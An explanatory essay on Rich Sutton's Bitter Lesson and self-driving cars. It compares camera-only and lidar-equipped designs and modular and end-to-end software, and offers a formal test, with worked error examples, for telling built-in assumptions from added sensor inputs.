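# The Bitter Lesson in self-driving: are lidar, maps and hand-designed modules built-in assumptions or better inputs?

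## Sutton's essay and the parts of a self-driving car

In a self-driving car, a computer steers, accelerates and brakes using data from sensors on the vehicle. People who build such cars disagree about which sensors the car needs, and about how much of the software engineers should write by hand and how much a neural network should learn from examples. In both disputes they often cite Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves through trial, error and reward, and he won the 2024 Turing Award. His essay does not mention cars, so its relevance to them depends on what exactly it claims and which part of the car is under discussion.

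### What the essay claims

Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His reason is that the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. Over the few years a research project lasts, the available computing power looks roughly constant. If it really were constant, almost the only way to improve a program would be to add more expert knowledge. But a little later far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform the rest.

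Sutton gives four cases. The first is chess, where Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on massive search, trying out moves and replies many steps deep. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed by the result. The case is less clear-cut than the essay suggests, because Deep Blue also judged positions by roughly 8,000 features, many drawn from expert chess knowledge, as the writer Michael Nielsen points out. Go followed the same course about 20 years later. Programs there combined search with self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns to estimate how good a position is.

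In speech recognition the turning point came earlier, in a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, statistical models that infer an unseen sequence, such as the words, from an observed one, such as the sounds. The statistical entrants won, and deep learning later went further in the same direction. Sutton's last case is computer vision, where early programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed descriptors of image patches. In his account, modern networks use only convolution (the same small filter applied all over the image) and certain invariances. These are still a small amount of built-in structure, though Sutton doesn't comment on this.

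Sutton sees the same pattern in each of these cases. Researchers build knowledge into their programs, which helps at first and gives them personal satisfaction, but in the long run progress levels off and the breakthrough comes from the opposite approach. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation. He also warns against building in the contents of human thought, such as "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". Much of a conventional driving program consists of simple ways to represent space, objects and other road users. Sutton wants researchers to build in only the methods that let a machine discover such things for itself.

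People who quote Sutton's claim tend to leave out its limits. He writes that using human knowledge and using computation need not conflict, but that in practice they tend to, because time spent on one is time not spent on the other and researchers become attached to their approach. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a "hard" reading, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that approaches built on human knowledge have historically lost. Sutton seems closer to the soft reading. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described the lesson as an empirical observation about one period of 70 years, which need not hold for the next 70.

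All four cases concern what a program does with its data, not which data it receives. A chess program gets the complete position whether it searches or applies expert rules, and the essay's account of the speech competition contrasts ways of analysing speech without mentioning microphones. Adding or removing a sensor did not decide the outcome in any of the cases. The question could hardly arise in chess and Go, where the whole board is visible, but much of a street is hidden from a car. The essay therefore contains no precedent for the claim that a car should do without lidar, or for the claim that it needs lidar.

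### What Sutton has said about driving and sensors

Sutton does not appear to have taken a public position on lidar or on camera-only cars. The closest he has come is in a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, recorded with Javed, his former student and co-founder. The host remarked that the newest self-driving companies train largely in simulation and that this works well. Javed responded by asking how many engineers had built the simulator and how often they had to repair it when it failed to match the road. Sutton added that "when it actually drives, again, something unexpected will happen". Their complaint was that people stood between the machine and its experience, and they did not discuss sensors.

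Javed said that some people lose proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are, and at first cannot walk. Over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. He meant this as an example of lifelong learning, but it is also a case of vision substituting for a missing sense after a long and difficult adjustment.

Sutton's own research with robots, if anything, points the other way. The reinforcement-learning group at Alberta built a small robot with what the University of Alberta's *The Critterbot and Zephyr* calls an "unusually rich set of redundant sensors". These included infrared proximity sensors, a gyroscope, a compass and microphones, and the robot took in data from more than 50 sources every 10 milliseconds. In *Horde* (2011), Sutton, Modayil and colleagues used a "multi-sensored mobile robot" to test a system that learned many predictions at once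 from the robot's stream of sensor data. This is weak evidence about cars, because the group wanted a rich stream of data for a learner and didn't have to mass-produce the robot. But the group evidently saw no contradiction between using general learning methods and giving a robot many sensors.

### What the car receives

The debate is mostly about three kinds of sensor, which Electrek (2026) summarises from a talk by Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. Cameras record the light that reaches them, giving high resolution and colour, but they perform worse in darkness and glare. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, so it measures distance directly and needs no daylight. Radar does something similar with radio waves. It works through fog, rain and snow, and measures speed using the Doppler effect, the shift in frequency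 that motion causes. If a car has several kinds of sensor, its software has to combine their readings into one estimate of the scene, which is called sensor fusion.

Many cars also carry an HD map, a detailed 3D record of lanes, signs and kerbs made beforehand. Unlike a sensor, it shows the street as it was when the mapping vehicle passed. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) nevertheless describes the map as "another input", a kind of memory the car uses alongside its live measurements.

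### One braking decision in a modular system

When an object suddenly appears from behind a parked car, "milliseconds really matter," Dolgov said in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. In an invented example, a car is travelling at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, when a child steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead. If the brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, the stopping distance is v²/2a = 11.1²/12, about 10.3 metres. That leaves 9.7 metres, or slightly less than 0.9 seconds, for everything that must happen between the moment light from the child first reaches a sensor and the moment the brakes take hold.

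In a modular system, people split this work into separate parts and design the messages that pass between them. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual chain, and information about the child passes through it as follows.

1. The sensors deliver camera images, a cloud of lidar points and radar returns.
2. Localisation software matches these against the HD map and computes the car's position in its lane.
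3. Perception software detects and classifies what is there. It adds a line to a list: pedestrian, 20 metres ahead, 1.5 metres to the right of the car's path, moving left at 1.5 metres per second.
4. Prediction software extends that motion over the next few seconds. The child will enter the car's path in one second, and the car will arrive in 1.8.
5. Planning software compares possible trajectories and selects one that stops short of the child.
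6. Control software converts the trajectory into brake pressure.

The list in step 3 is a structured representation, meaning it describes the scene in terms that people chose. Because engineers can read the list, they can trace a failure to a specific part of the system. If the car fails to brake for a child, they can use the log to check whether the child was missing from the list, the prediction was wrong, or the prediction was right but the plan was bad. They can then repair or replace the part that failed.

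The same list can lose information. Suppose that a third of a second earlier, the only sign of the child was a shoe under the van's bumper. The perception software finds too little evidence of a pedestrian and adds nothing to the list. The planning software uses only the list, so it keeps the car at 40 km/h even though the shoe is in the image. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the central weakness of modular designs as planning from delayed or simplified abstractions that discard part of what the sensors recorded. They add that engineers often tune perception for detection scores that are only weakly related to good driving. Errors also pass from one step to the next, as *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) notes, so a wrong speed in step 3 becomes a wrong path in step 4 and a wrong manoeuvre in step 5.

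### The same decision in an end-to-end system

An end-to-end system sends the same measurements through a network that engineers train as a whole. In the simplest version, the network takes in images and outputs a steering angle and a brake command. The layers in between contain learned numbers with no fixed meaning, and the system need not include an explicit entry such as "pedestrian, 20 metres".

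The training procedure replaces the designed messages. Suppose a recording shows a human driver braking with strength b at a given moment. The network produces its own value, b̂, and the training program computes an error such as (b̂ − b)². It then works backwards through the network, calculates how much each internal number contributed to the error, and shifts each one slightly in the direction that reduces it. The correction reaches every layer, including the first ones, which process raw pixels. If human drivers tend to slow down when a shoe appears under a van, the error is lower when the early layers preserve the shoe than when they blur it away, so the network can learn to keep that detail without anyone defining "partly hidden pedestrian" as a category.

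However, the network may not learn the right cue. In many recordings the car ahead brakes at the same moment as the human driver, so a network could learn to follow brake lights and ignore shoes. Researchers call this causal confusion, meaning that the network relies on a cue that merely accompanies the right action. It is hard to detect from outside. Andrew Miller writes in *Seeing Like a Sedan* that when such a car brakes, an engineer cannot be certain whether the cause was a red light, a pedestrian or some unrelated pattern in the image. That may be too strong, since engineers can test a network with altered images, but they cannot read the cause directly from a log.

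Few current systems match either description exactly. Guan and colleagues point to UniAD, a research system that keeps recognisable stages for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction but organises all of them around the final plan. They call a system end-to-end if its parts are coupled through the driving objective, whatever those parts are. Their definition also allows camera images, lidar, radar, HD maps, route commands and even language as inputs.

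### Training, testing and supervision

Training on the recorded brake command is imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy the decisions of a human or an expert program. A well-known weakness is that once a learned driver strays a little from what the expert would have done, it enters situations that the recordings rarely contain, makes larger errors there, and strays further. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, the common remedy is a second phase of reinforcement learning, often in simulation, that rewards safety and smoothness directly.

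Sutton later told Patel that large language models are partly "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because they learn to mimic people. He was talking about text, but the same reasoning would apply to a network that copies human drivers. By that standard, a company that replaces its hand-written modules with such a network has moved only part of the way from relying on human knowledge to learning from experience.

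Developers test driving systems in two ways. In an open-loop test, they compare the system's plan with a recording, and the plan has no effect on what comes next. In a closed-loop test, the system drives, usually in a simulator. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines closed-loop tests as those where each prediction affects later observations and the behaviour of surrounding road users. In the example of the child and the van, if the human in the recording had already slowed to 25 km/h, an open-loop test would put the system at 25 km/h too, and developers would not see that it would have arrived at 40. They would see this in a closed-loop test, but the simulated traffic may behave unrealistically. As a compromise, *DriveE2E* (2025) simulates the views of the car under test but moves all other road users along real recorded paths, so they don't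 react to the car.

The main division among self-driving cars on the road is between supervised and driverless operation. The industry grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Stratechery's *Elon Dreams and Bitter Lessons* summarises Level 2 as automated steering and speed under constant human supervision, and Level 4 as driving that never requires a human to take over, but only under predefined conditions. If a supervised car overlooks the child, the person behind the wheel may still brake in time. The mistake is then recorded as an intervention, whereas in a driverless car it would be recorded as a collision, so a crash rate from one kind of operation is weak evidence about the other.

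### Two questions in one debate

On 22 April 2019, less than six weeks after Sutton published his essay, Tesla held a public presentation on autonomy. As Miller recounts, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that "anyone relying on lidar is doomed", and Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, called lidar a shortcut that gives "a false sense of progress". Karpathy argued that people drive with their eyes, and that road signs and traffic lights exist for eyes, so images contain what a driver needs. The language resembles Sutton's warning about methods that help at first and later hold researchers back, but Karpathy's argument is about the information in images, and it could be true or false whatever one thinks of hand-written software.

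Later commentary linked the Bitter Lesson more firmly to the choice of sensors. Stratechery quoted the essay at length in 2024 to support Tesla's bet on "nothing but AI", and suggested that Waymo's mixture of approaches would prove a dead end if the lesson held for cars that can drive anywhere. But it argued for cameras alone on cost, because cheap cars sell in large numbers and so collect more driving data. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) described Tesla's approach in a single phrase as "camera-only, end-to-end". According to excerpts in a forum post, *Waymo’s co-ceo presents on AI driving*, Dolgov treated the two subjects separately. He applied the Bitter Lesson to the use of structure inside a model, and argued for several kinds of sensor because they provide redundancy and rely on different physics.

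He has a product to defend, as Musk does, but the history of the field supports him on this point, since engineers have built all four combinations.

| | Cameras only | Cameras with lidar and sometimes radar |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly hand-designed software | Ernst Dickmanns' Mercedes sedans (1994) | Boss, Carnegie Mellon's winner of the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge |
| End-to-end learned software | PilotNet, Nvidia's steering network (2016); Tesla since 2024 | TransFuser, a research system; Waymo's current model, with a separate layer that checks its plans |

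How much of the software should be learned is therefore a separate question from what inputs it should receive. Dickmanns' cars had no lidar, but their software used many human ideas about where in an image to look. TransFuser takes lidar data and learns what to do with it.

The answers may still depend on each other. As a network gets better at estimating distance from images, lidar can add less, so progress on the first question can change the answer to the second. A sensor can also help without being on the customer's car. Karpathy, in remarks that Stratechery quotes, said that Tesla uses lidar on some of its own vehicles during training and then deploys a network that uses only cameras. Because Tesla and Waymo differ in their sensors, maps, software and how they operate, comparing their fleets cannot isolate the effect of any one of these. That requires an ablation, an experiment that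 adds or removes a single component and keeps the rest fixed.

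## A test for telling an assumption from an input

An ablation can show that a car drives worse without some part, but not why. The part may have supplied a measurement that no amount of training could replace, or it may have done something the network would have learned to do itself from ten times as much data. Sutton's warning about built-in knowledge applies to the second kind of part. With a little formalism, one can often tell the two kinds apart before seeing any results.

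### Restrictions, preferences and inputs

Let x be everything the car measures at a given moment. A driving program is a function f that turns x into an action, and training is a search through a family F of such functions. An input is a variable that the functions in F may depend on. An inductive bias is anything, other than the data, that limits F or makes the search more likely to find some functions in F than others.

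*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) distinguishes restrictions, which remove functions from F, from soft biases, which keep every function but favour some. Convolution is the usual example of a restriction. It takes a network in which every pixel connects to every unit, deletes most of the connections and forces the rest to share values, so the network has to treat a pedestrian on the left of the image like one on the right. The soft version keeps all the connections and adds a penalty that grows as the network departs from the convolutional pattern.

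Wilson's simplest demonstration fits curves of the form Σ wⱼxʲ with a penalty Σ γʲwⱼ², where γ is greater than 1, so higher powers are penalised more heavily. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit is straight, even though the model allows a 15th-degree curve. Across three problems and a range of data sizes, this penalised curve did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree curve. Wilson also cites work in which a soft preference for symmetry often matched a hard-coded rule when the symmetry was exact, and clearly beat it when the symmetry was only approximate.

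*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentators on language models, argues that soft constraints shape what a large network learns more than the hard limits of its model family do. According to the reply, two of the commentators, Rawski and Heinz, doubt that the distinction between soft and hard constraints makes sense. For driving, the distinction at least has a practical meaning, since a bias is soft if more data can overturn it and hard if not.

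Every learner needs biases. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) finds them in a network's architecture, its starting weights, the training algorithm, the point at which training stops and the definition of error. According to *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014), success depends on how well the bias matches reality. So an assumption is not in itself an objection to a driving program. We have to ask what happens when the assumption is wrong.

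A standard bound that Wilson reproduces gives part of the answer. Assign each function h a weight P(h) before training, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. If errors lie between 0 and 1 and the n training examples are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Suppose δ is 5% and the function that drives well has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The square root is then about 19 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 1.9 with a million. Better built-in preferences might raise the weight to 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which cuts the two figures to 6.0 and 0.6. That is an improvement of about 13 points on the small data set and 1.3 on the large one. But if a hard restriction excludes the function, its weight is zero and the logarithm is infinite, however much data there is. The bound is a guarantee, not a forecast, and successive seconds of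 driving are far from independent. Still, it reproduces Sutton's pattern, in which good preferences matter less as data grow but wrong restrictions remain harmful.

### Why another input cannot raise the best achievable error

Let C be the camera data, L the lidar data and Y what the car has to get right, such as whether there is a hazard ahead. Let R(f) be the average error of a program f, R*(C) the lowest average error that any function of the camera data can reach, and R*(C, L) the lowest that any function of both the camera and lidar data can reach.

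For any camera-only program f, the program g(C, L) = f(C) takes lidar data as input but doesn't use it. It has the same error, R(g) = R(f), so any error achievable with the camera alone is also achievable with both sensors. Therefore R*(C, L) ≤ R*(C).

The proof works for any L, including radar, a map or a thermometer. The two sides are equal when the extra reading never improves the best decision, so the result is "no worse" rather than "strictly better".

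The proof also implies that, in the formal sense, leaving out the lidar restricts F. A camera-only driver is a function of camera and lidar data that must give the same answer whatever the lidar reads. This point is weaker than it sounds, since it applies to every sensor a car lacks, such as a thermal camera. But it does show that adding a lidar is not in itself an assumption.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) calls the condition that makes the proof work "optional ignorance". For any prediction a model could make without the extra variable, the model family must contain a model that makes the same prediction whatever the variable's value. Many learning systems meet this condition, often by setting some weights to zero.

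A real car's computer has a fixed capacity, so processing lidar data may force engineers to shrink the camera network, in which case the old camera-only program is no longer in the family. The proof also assumes that the lidar data arrive in time and that the new hardware doesn't block the cameras' view, and it doesn't account for cost.

### What a hand-designed summary can lose

Suppose software condenses the sensor data X into a summary T = t(X), such as a list of objects, and the planner receives only T. By the data-processing inequality, I(T; Y) ≤ I(X; Y), where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Processing can preserve or lose information about Y, but it can't add any. It also can't reduce the lowest achievable error. Any planner h that uses the summary is also a function of the raw data, h(t(X)), so R*(X) ≤ R*(T).

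Dolgov told Understanding AI that no list of variables people could write down is enough for good driving, because "there's a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer." On the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2026, he gave the example of a Waymo car in San Francisco that was edging around a stopped bus when it detected a pedestrian on the far side, slowed and moved wider. A person then walked out. Dolgov at first suspected noise or coincidence, since none of the sensors can see through a bus, but lidar pulses had passed underneath and returned a faint, noisy trace of moving feet.

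The lidar supplied the trace as an input, and the software kept it. An engineer with Dolgov's first reaction might well have written a filter to discard it, and that filter would have been a built-in assumption. We can't tell from one log how a camera-only car would have fared.

The inequality also applies to learned summaries, since each layer of a neural network can only preserve or lose information from the layer before it. But end-to-end training uses driving errors to adjust what each layer discards, while a fixed list discards the same things however much data the company collects.

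A designer can also keep the list and avoid the loss. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company describes a network whose components exchange learned numerical descriptions, with objects and road layout available as well. If the planner receives both X and T, then R*(X, T) = R*(X), because T was a function of X all along. The list costs some computation but removes nothing. (Strictly, Waymo's planner receives a learned condensation of X, so this holds only as far as that condensation keeps what matters.)

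Hand-designed summaries never add information, but they can make it easier for a model to use. Xu and colleagues explain this by measuring information relative to what a particular family of models can extract. An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same information for someone with unlimited computing power, but a language model can use only the plain text, so decryption creates *usable* information. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features in general. A hand-written distance estimate can help a small network in this way. A larger network may learn to extract the distance itself, and then the estimate's only remaining effect is to discard information.

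Tesla and Waymo disagree about whether lidar is in the same position. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president of AI, said in February 2026 that "the cameras have enough information already" and that extracting it is an AI problem, as the financial site Finviz reported. Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo told Axios that AI "can only make sense of what it sees". They differ over the conditional mutual information I(L; Y | C), which is how much information lidar adds about the hazard when the camera data is already available. Elluswamy's position implies that it is close to zero, and Thirumalai's implies that it is larger.

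If Elluswamy is right, lidar works like a precomputed feature: it gives the network distances it could have worked out from images, which helps a weak network but not a good enough one. That seems to be the strongest argument for applying the Bitter Lesson to sensors. Even then, lidar would become an unnecessary expense but would not limit what the car can learn. If Thirumalai is right, lidar remains useful even as networks improve.

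### Three sources of error in a trained system

So far the comparison has been between ideal programs. Companies deploy trained ones, and learning theory treats the two differently. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023), for example, separates the statistical side of learning, which concerns how complex the family of functions is, from the computational side, which concerns whether an algorithm can find a good function in it. The error of a trained program then has three parts:

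- **Approximation error** is the error of the best function in F. It includes mistakes that nobody could avoid with the measurements available.
- **Estimation error** is the extra error from choosing a function on limited data, which may favour one that merely happened to fit the recordings.
- **Optimisation error** is the change in error because training stops at some other function than the one that fits the recordings best.

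The claim that more sensors are always better covers only approximation error, and only if the enlarged family still contains the old camera-only programs.

Each added input can raise estimation error. Suppose a learner keeps a table of how often each combination of readings coincided with a hazard. With 100 possible camera readings and 1,000 recordings, each row has ten examples on average. Adding a lidar with 100 possible readings expands the table to 10,000 rows, at least nine in ten of them empty. This affects neural networks much less because they generalise across similar readings, but they still have more to learn. Optimisation error can also rise, for instance if training finds an adequate solution from the images and never makes proper use of the lidar. When researchers report that an extra input made a driving network worse, estimation and optimisation error are the places to look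 for the cause.

All three parts of the test assume a fixed mix of situations, but in closed-loop driving the car's own actions affect which situations it meets. An added input can then be another source of causal confusion. It can't make the best possible driving program worse, but it may lead training on recordings away from that program.

The split also makes precise a claim Dolgov made at Y Combinator's Startup School. He conceded that cameras might be enough to roughly match a human driver, but said that for much higher safety, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early", according to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026). In an invented example, a camera-only system trained on n examples has an error of 1% + 1/√n, and a system with lidar has 0.1% + 2/√n, since it has more to learn but a lower floor. At 2,500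 examples the camera-only system has the lower error, 3% against 4.1%. The curves cross at about 12,000 examples, and at a million the camera-only system is at 1.1% and the lidar system at 0.3%. If the real curves look like this, anyone comparing the systems early would pick the wrong one. Dolgov has not shown that they do, and if Elluswamy is right about the cameras, the two floors are the same.

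### Two sensors and a bad rule

A small example shows how a good sensor and a bad rule can produce a worse car. A hazard is present in 10% of cases. A camera and a lidar each report "hazard" or "no hazard", and each is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a hazard. Their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases, the reports come out on average like this:

| Sensors that report a hazard | Hazard present | No hazard |
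|---|---|---|
| Both | 81 | 9 |
| Camera only | 9 | 81 |
| Lidar only | 9 | 81 |
| Neither | 1 | 729 |

The camera reports a hazard in 180 cases, and the hazard is real in 90 of them. A car that brakes on every report makes 90 needless stops and misses 10 hazards, which is 100 errors. A car that never brakes also makes 100 errors, all of them misses. No rule that uses only the camera does better, so the lowest error rate with the camera alone is 10%.

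When the car has both sensors, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hazard for each row. If both sensors report a hazard, the probability is 81/90, or 90%. If only one does, it is 9/90, or 10%, and if neither does, it is 1/730, or about 0.1%. To make the fewest errors, the car should brake only when a hazard is more likely than not, which here means when both sensors report one. It then makes 9 needless stops and misses 9 + 9 + 1 = 19 hazards, for a total of 28 errors, or 2.8%.

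Now suppose an engineer writes the rule "brake if either sensor reports a hazard". The car misses only one hazard, but it makes 9 + 81 + 81 = 171 needless stops, for a total of 172 errors, or 17.2%. The car with two sensors now makes more errors than the car with one. The lidar is the same as before, so the rule causes the extra errors.

Musk has made an argument of this kind against lidar. According to a participant in the forum thread *Waymo’s co-ceo presents on AI driving*, he has said that combining sensors can reduce safety because someone has to hard-code which sensor to trust when they disagree. That is a fair objection to a rule like the one above, but a weaker one to a system that learns from examples how much weight to give each reading. Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that each sensor in Waymo's system has its own encoder, a network that turns raw readings into learned numbers. The software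 then combines these numbers, rather than forming a separate picture from each sensor and comparing the pictures.

The either-sensor rule makes sense in some cars, though. Equal counting treats a missed child and a needless stop as equally bad. Suppose instead that a miss is as bad as 20 needless stops. Following the camera alone then scores 90 + 10 × 20 = 290, where lower is better. Braking only when both sensors agree scores 9 + 19 × 20 = 389, and braking when either reports a hazard scores 171 + 20 = 191. The either-sensor rule is now the best, and braking only when both agree, which was best under equal counting, is worse than having no lidar. The proof holds under both ways of counting, since the best rule with both sensors still beats the best rule with one. But a hand-written rule contains a judgement about how bad each error is, and that judgement may not match the task.

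The gain shrinks when the sensors make the same mistakes. Suppose that in a fraction ρ of cases the lidar is right or wrong exactly when the camera is, and that otherwise its mistakes are independent. Repeating the calculation with equal costs gives a best error of 2.8% + 7.2% × ρ. At ρ = 0.5 the error is 6.4%, and at ρ = 1 it is back at 10%, so the second sensor adds nothing. A second camera beside the first would probably have a high ρ in low sun, because the same glare blinds both. Dolgov's case for sensors that rely on different physics amounts to a claim that ρ is low for lidar and radar.

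The reports are also a crude summary. Suppose the camera is always right in the 80% of cases with good light and right half the time in the dark. It is still right 90% of the time overall. But if the software passes on the image's brightness along with the report, the car can trust the camera in good light and never brake in the dark. It then misses only the hazards that occur in darkness, which are 20 in 1,000 cases, so its error is 2%. In this example, passing on more information from the old sensor reduces error more than adding the new sensor did.

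If darkness doesn't affect the lidar, adding it to this improved camera system leaves the number of errors unchanged. Only half of the lidar's hazard detections in the dark are correct, so braking on them adds as many needless stops as it prevents misses. But if a miss counts as much as 20 needless stops, the lidar helps. The camera-only car does best by braking in every dark case, which gives a total equivalent to 180 needless stops. The car with lidar can brake only when the lidar detects something, which reduces the total to 58. A sensor's value therefore depends on the software that interprets its data and on how much worse a collision is than a needless stop.

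### Cases that are hard to classify

To tell whether a sensor is an assumption or an input, it is more useful to ask what training can do with its readings than whether a person chose it. Engineers decide whether to put a lidar on a car, but Tesla's engineers also decide how many cameras its cars carry, where they point, and what resolution and exposure they use. If human judgement in choosing a sensor made it an assumption, camera-only cars would be full of assumptions too, and the word would not distinguish one sensor from another.

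The way a network processes lidar data can build in an assumption, even though the lidar itself is an input. If a network sorts lidar points into boxes half a metre wide and keeps one average per box, it can merge a child standing against a parked car with the car. The boxes are an assumption about how much detail driving requires. A camera network that shrinks every image before reading it builds in the same kind of assumption. An experiment that adds lidar together with a lidar-specific architecture therefore changes two things, and a poor result could come from either.

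HD maps are harder to classify. Waymo counts its map as an input but also calls it a "prior", and both words can be accurate because one car can use the same map in two ways. The map is an input if the network receives it alongside live sensor data and can learn to rely on it less where the road has changed. It acts as an assumption if the software forces the car's path to follow the mapped lanes.

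Tesla uses lidar on some training vehicles, but its deployed cars have none. Lidar is therefore not an input by the definition above, and it can't reduce the lowest error achievable from camera data. It can help the trained network get closer to that error by supplying accurate distances to learn from.

### Brooks's reply to Sutton

Six days after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that learning systems still rely on human ingenuity, but in different places. Convolutional networks succeed in part because people built in the idea that an object can appear anywhere in the image. He thought a network would need many orders of magnitude more computation to learn this from scratch. People also choose the architecture, design the training procedure and label the examples. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to ignore this work.

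In one of Brooks's examples, a network trained for autonomous cars read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit. He thought no human would make that mistake, because people know that stop signs are red and see a surface's colour as stable when the light changes. In his view, people are putting knowledge into the machine whether they build that ability in directly or collect huge labelled data sets to teach it.

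That equivalence is the weakest part of his argument. Labelling may take as much work as hand-coding, but a company can correct a gap in its training data by adding data, whereas more data will not recover useful information that a fixed stage of colour processing discards. Brooks makes a stronger point when he asks for a count of everything a solution uses, including energy. He put the computers in self-driving cars at about 2,500 watts, against 20 for a human brain. His figure dates from 2019, but a car's power supply is still limited, and a network too large to run on the vehicle can't be used to control its braking.

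The first commenter on his reply suggested something close to a formal criterion, that built-in knowledge should rule out incorrect solutions but not correct ones. In the notation used here, F should shrink without losing the function that drives best. It is far from obvious how to achieve that, because nobody knows beforehand which function drives best.

### Structure that fights scale and structure that channels it

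Dolgov accepts the Bitter Lesson and tries to specify which kinds of structure it rules out. In his 2026 talk, excerpted in *Waymo’s co-ceo presents on AI driving*, he said that "structure that fights scale will always lose" and that structure that "channels scale always wins". He argued that the physical world has structure, such as the laws of physics, the rules of the road and objects that behave fairly predictably. In his view, developers can add this structure to learned representations to improve performance and make the system easier to check.

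The slogan is close to circular on its own. If "fights scale" only means that a structure lost once data and computation grew, the distinction can be drawn only after the outcome is known, so it can't predict which structures will lose. Dolgov gave a more testable criterion on Cheeky Pint. He said that some intermediate representations, such as objects, roads, signs and speed limits, are known to be correct, and that they are "not sufficient, but they're not generality limiting". He also said that an end-to-end system should not force information through a "narrow funnel" between its parts.

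Before training begins, an engineer can check whether sensor information can reach the driving decision without passing through the object list. If it can, the list does not raise the best achievable error. If it can't, the list may raise that error, because by the data-processing inequality it can lose sensor information but not add any. This test only identifies structure that may do harm, and can't show that harmless structure will help.

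Dolgov expects an object list to help with training in simulation. Generating realistic camera, lidar and radar data for every simulated moment takes a lot of computing. With an object list, a developer can run part of the training on compact descriptions of traffic and get more practice from the same amount of computing. The list also makes it easier to specify what counts as good driving, which reinforcement learning requires. This is a plausible account of how built-in structure could help a system make use of more computing. But the car can't learn about a shoe under a van from a simulator built on object lists if the list has no entry for shoes. Dolgov said that developers need both kinds of training, on object lists and on simulated sensor data.

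Sutton might not accept even this much, since he lists objects among the things researchers should leave for machines to discover. Theory won't settle the disagreement in general. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) concludes that the advantage of one network architecture over another depends heavily on the data and the task.

A developer can still gather evidence before the final outcome is known by training systems with and without the structure on different amounts of data. If the structure's advantage is 8 percentage points with 1,000 hours of driving, 4 with 10,000 and 2 with 100,000, it looks like a substitute for data. If the advantage holds steady or grows, Dolgov's description fits better. The same experiment works for a sensor. If Elluswamy is right, lidar's advantage should shrink towards zero as camera networks improve, whereas Thirumalai's view implies that it should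 level off above zero. The developer has to extrapolate these trends to fleets far larger than any experiment, and they may not hold at that scale.

### A checklist for each part of the car

1. **Does the part bring in a measurement that the car would otherwise lack?** If so, it is an input, whoever chose it. If it only reworks existing measurements, it cannot add information, though it may make information easier to use.
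2. **Can the original data get past it?** A summary that replaces the data can lose something for good. A summary that travels alongside the data costs only computation.
3. **Can training overrule it?** A preference that enough evidence can reverse is a smaller risk than a fixed rule. A fixed rule may still be worth having where a company wants a guarantee, but then it should count as a restriction.
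4. **Which error does it change?** Better measurements can lower the floor. Good assumptions mostly reduce the data or training needed to approach it.
5. **How does its advantage change with more data and larger networks?** A result at one size can't distinguish a lasting benefit from a head start.
6. **What else changed in the comparison?** A new sensor often arrives with a new architecture, a new fusion rule and a smaller share of the computer for everything else.

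## What cameras, lidar and radar measure, and what software can recover

Tesla and Waymo disagree about how much lidar adds when a car already has cameras. Each sensor measures something different and fails in different conditions. The value of adding lidar also depends on how much a network can work out from camera images, which contain no direct measurement of distance.

### From light and radio waves to numbers

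A camera lens sends the light from each direction to a different pixel of the image sensor. Each pixel in effect counts the photons that arrive during the exposure, so its value gives the brightness in one direction, but not how far the light has travelled. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, one pixel covers 1 cm of a surface 20 metres away and 5 cm at 100 metres. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide therefore fills about 34 by 10 pixels at 100 metres.

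If a lidar pulse takes t seconds to reach an object and return, the object is ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. An echo from 100 metres away takes about 667 nanoseconds. A timing error of a tenth of a nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 1.5 cm at any range. Waymo claims "millimeter precision" for its lidar, while a few centimetres is more typical of car lidars.

However, lidar takes fewer samples than a camera. If neighbouring pulses are a tenth of a degree apart, about 700 hit the pedestrian at 20 metres but only 28 at 100 metres, where the pedestrian covers 340 of the camera's pixels. Lidar also cannot detect the colour of a traffic light.

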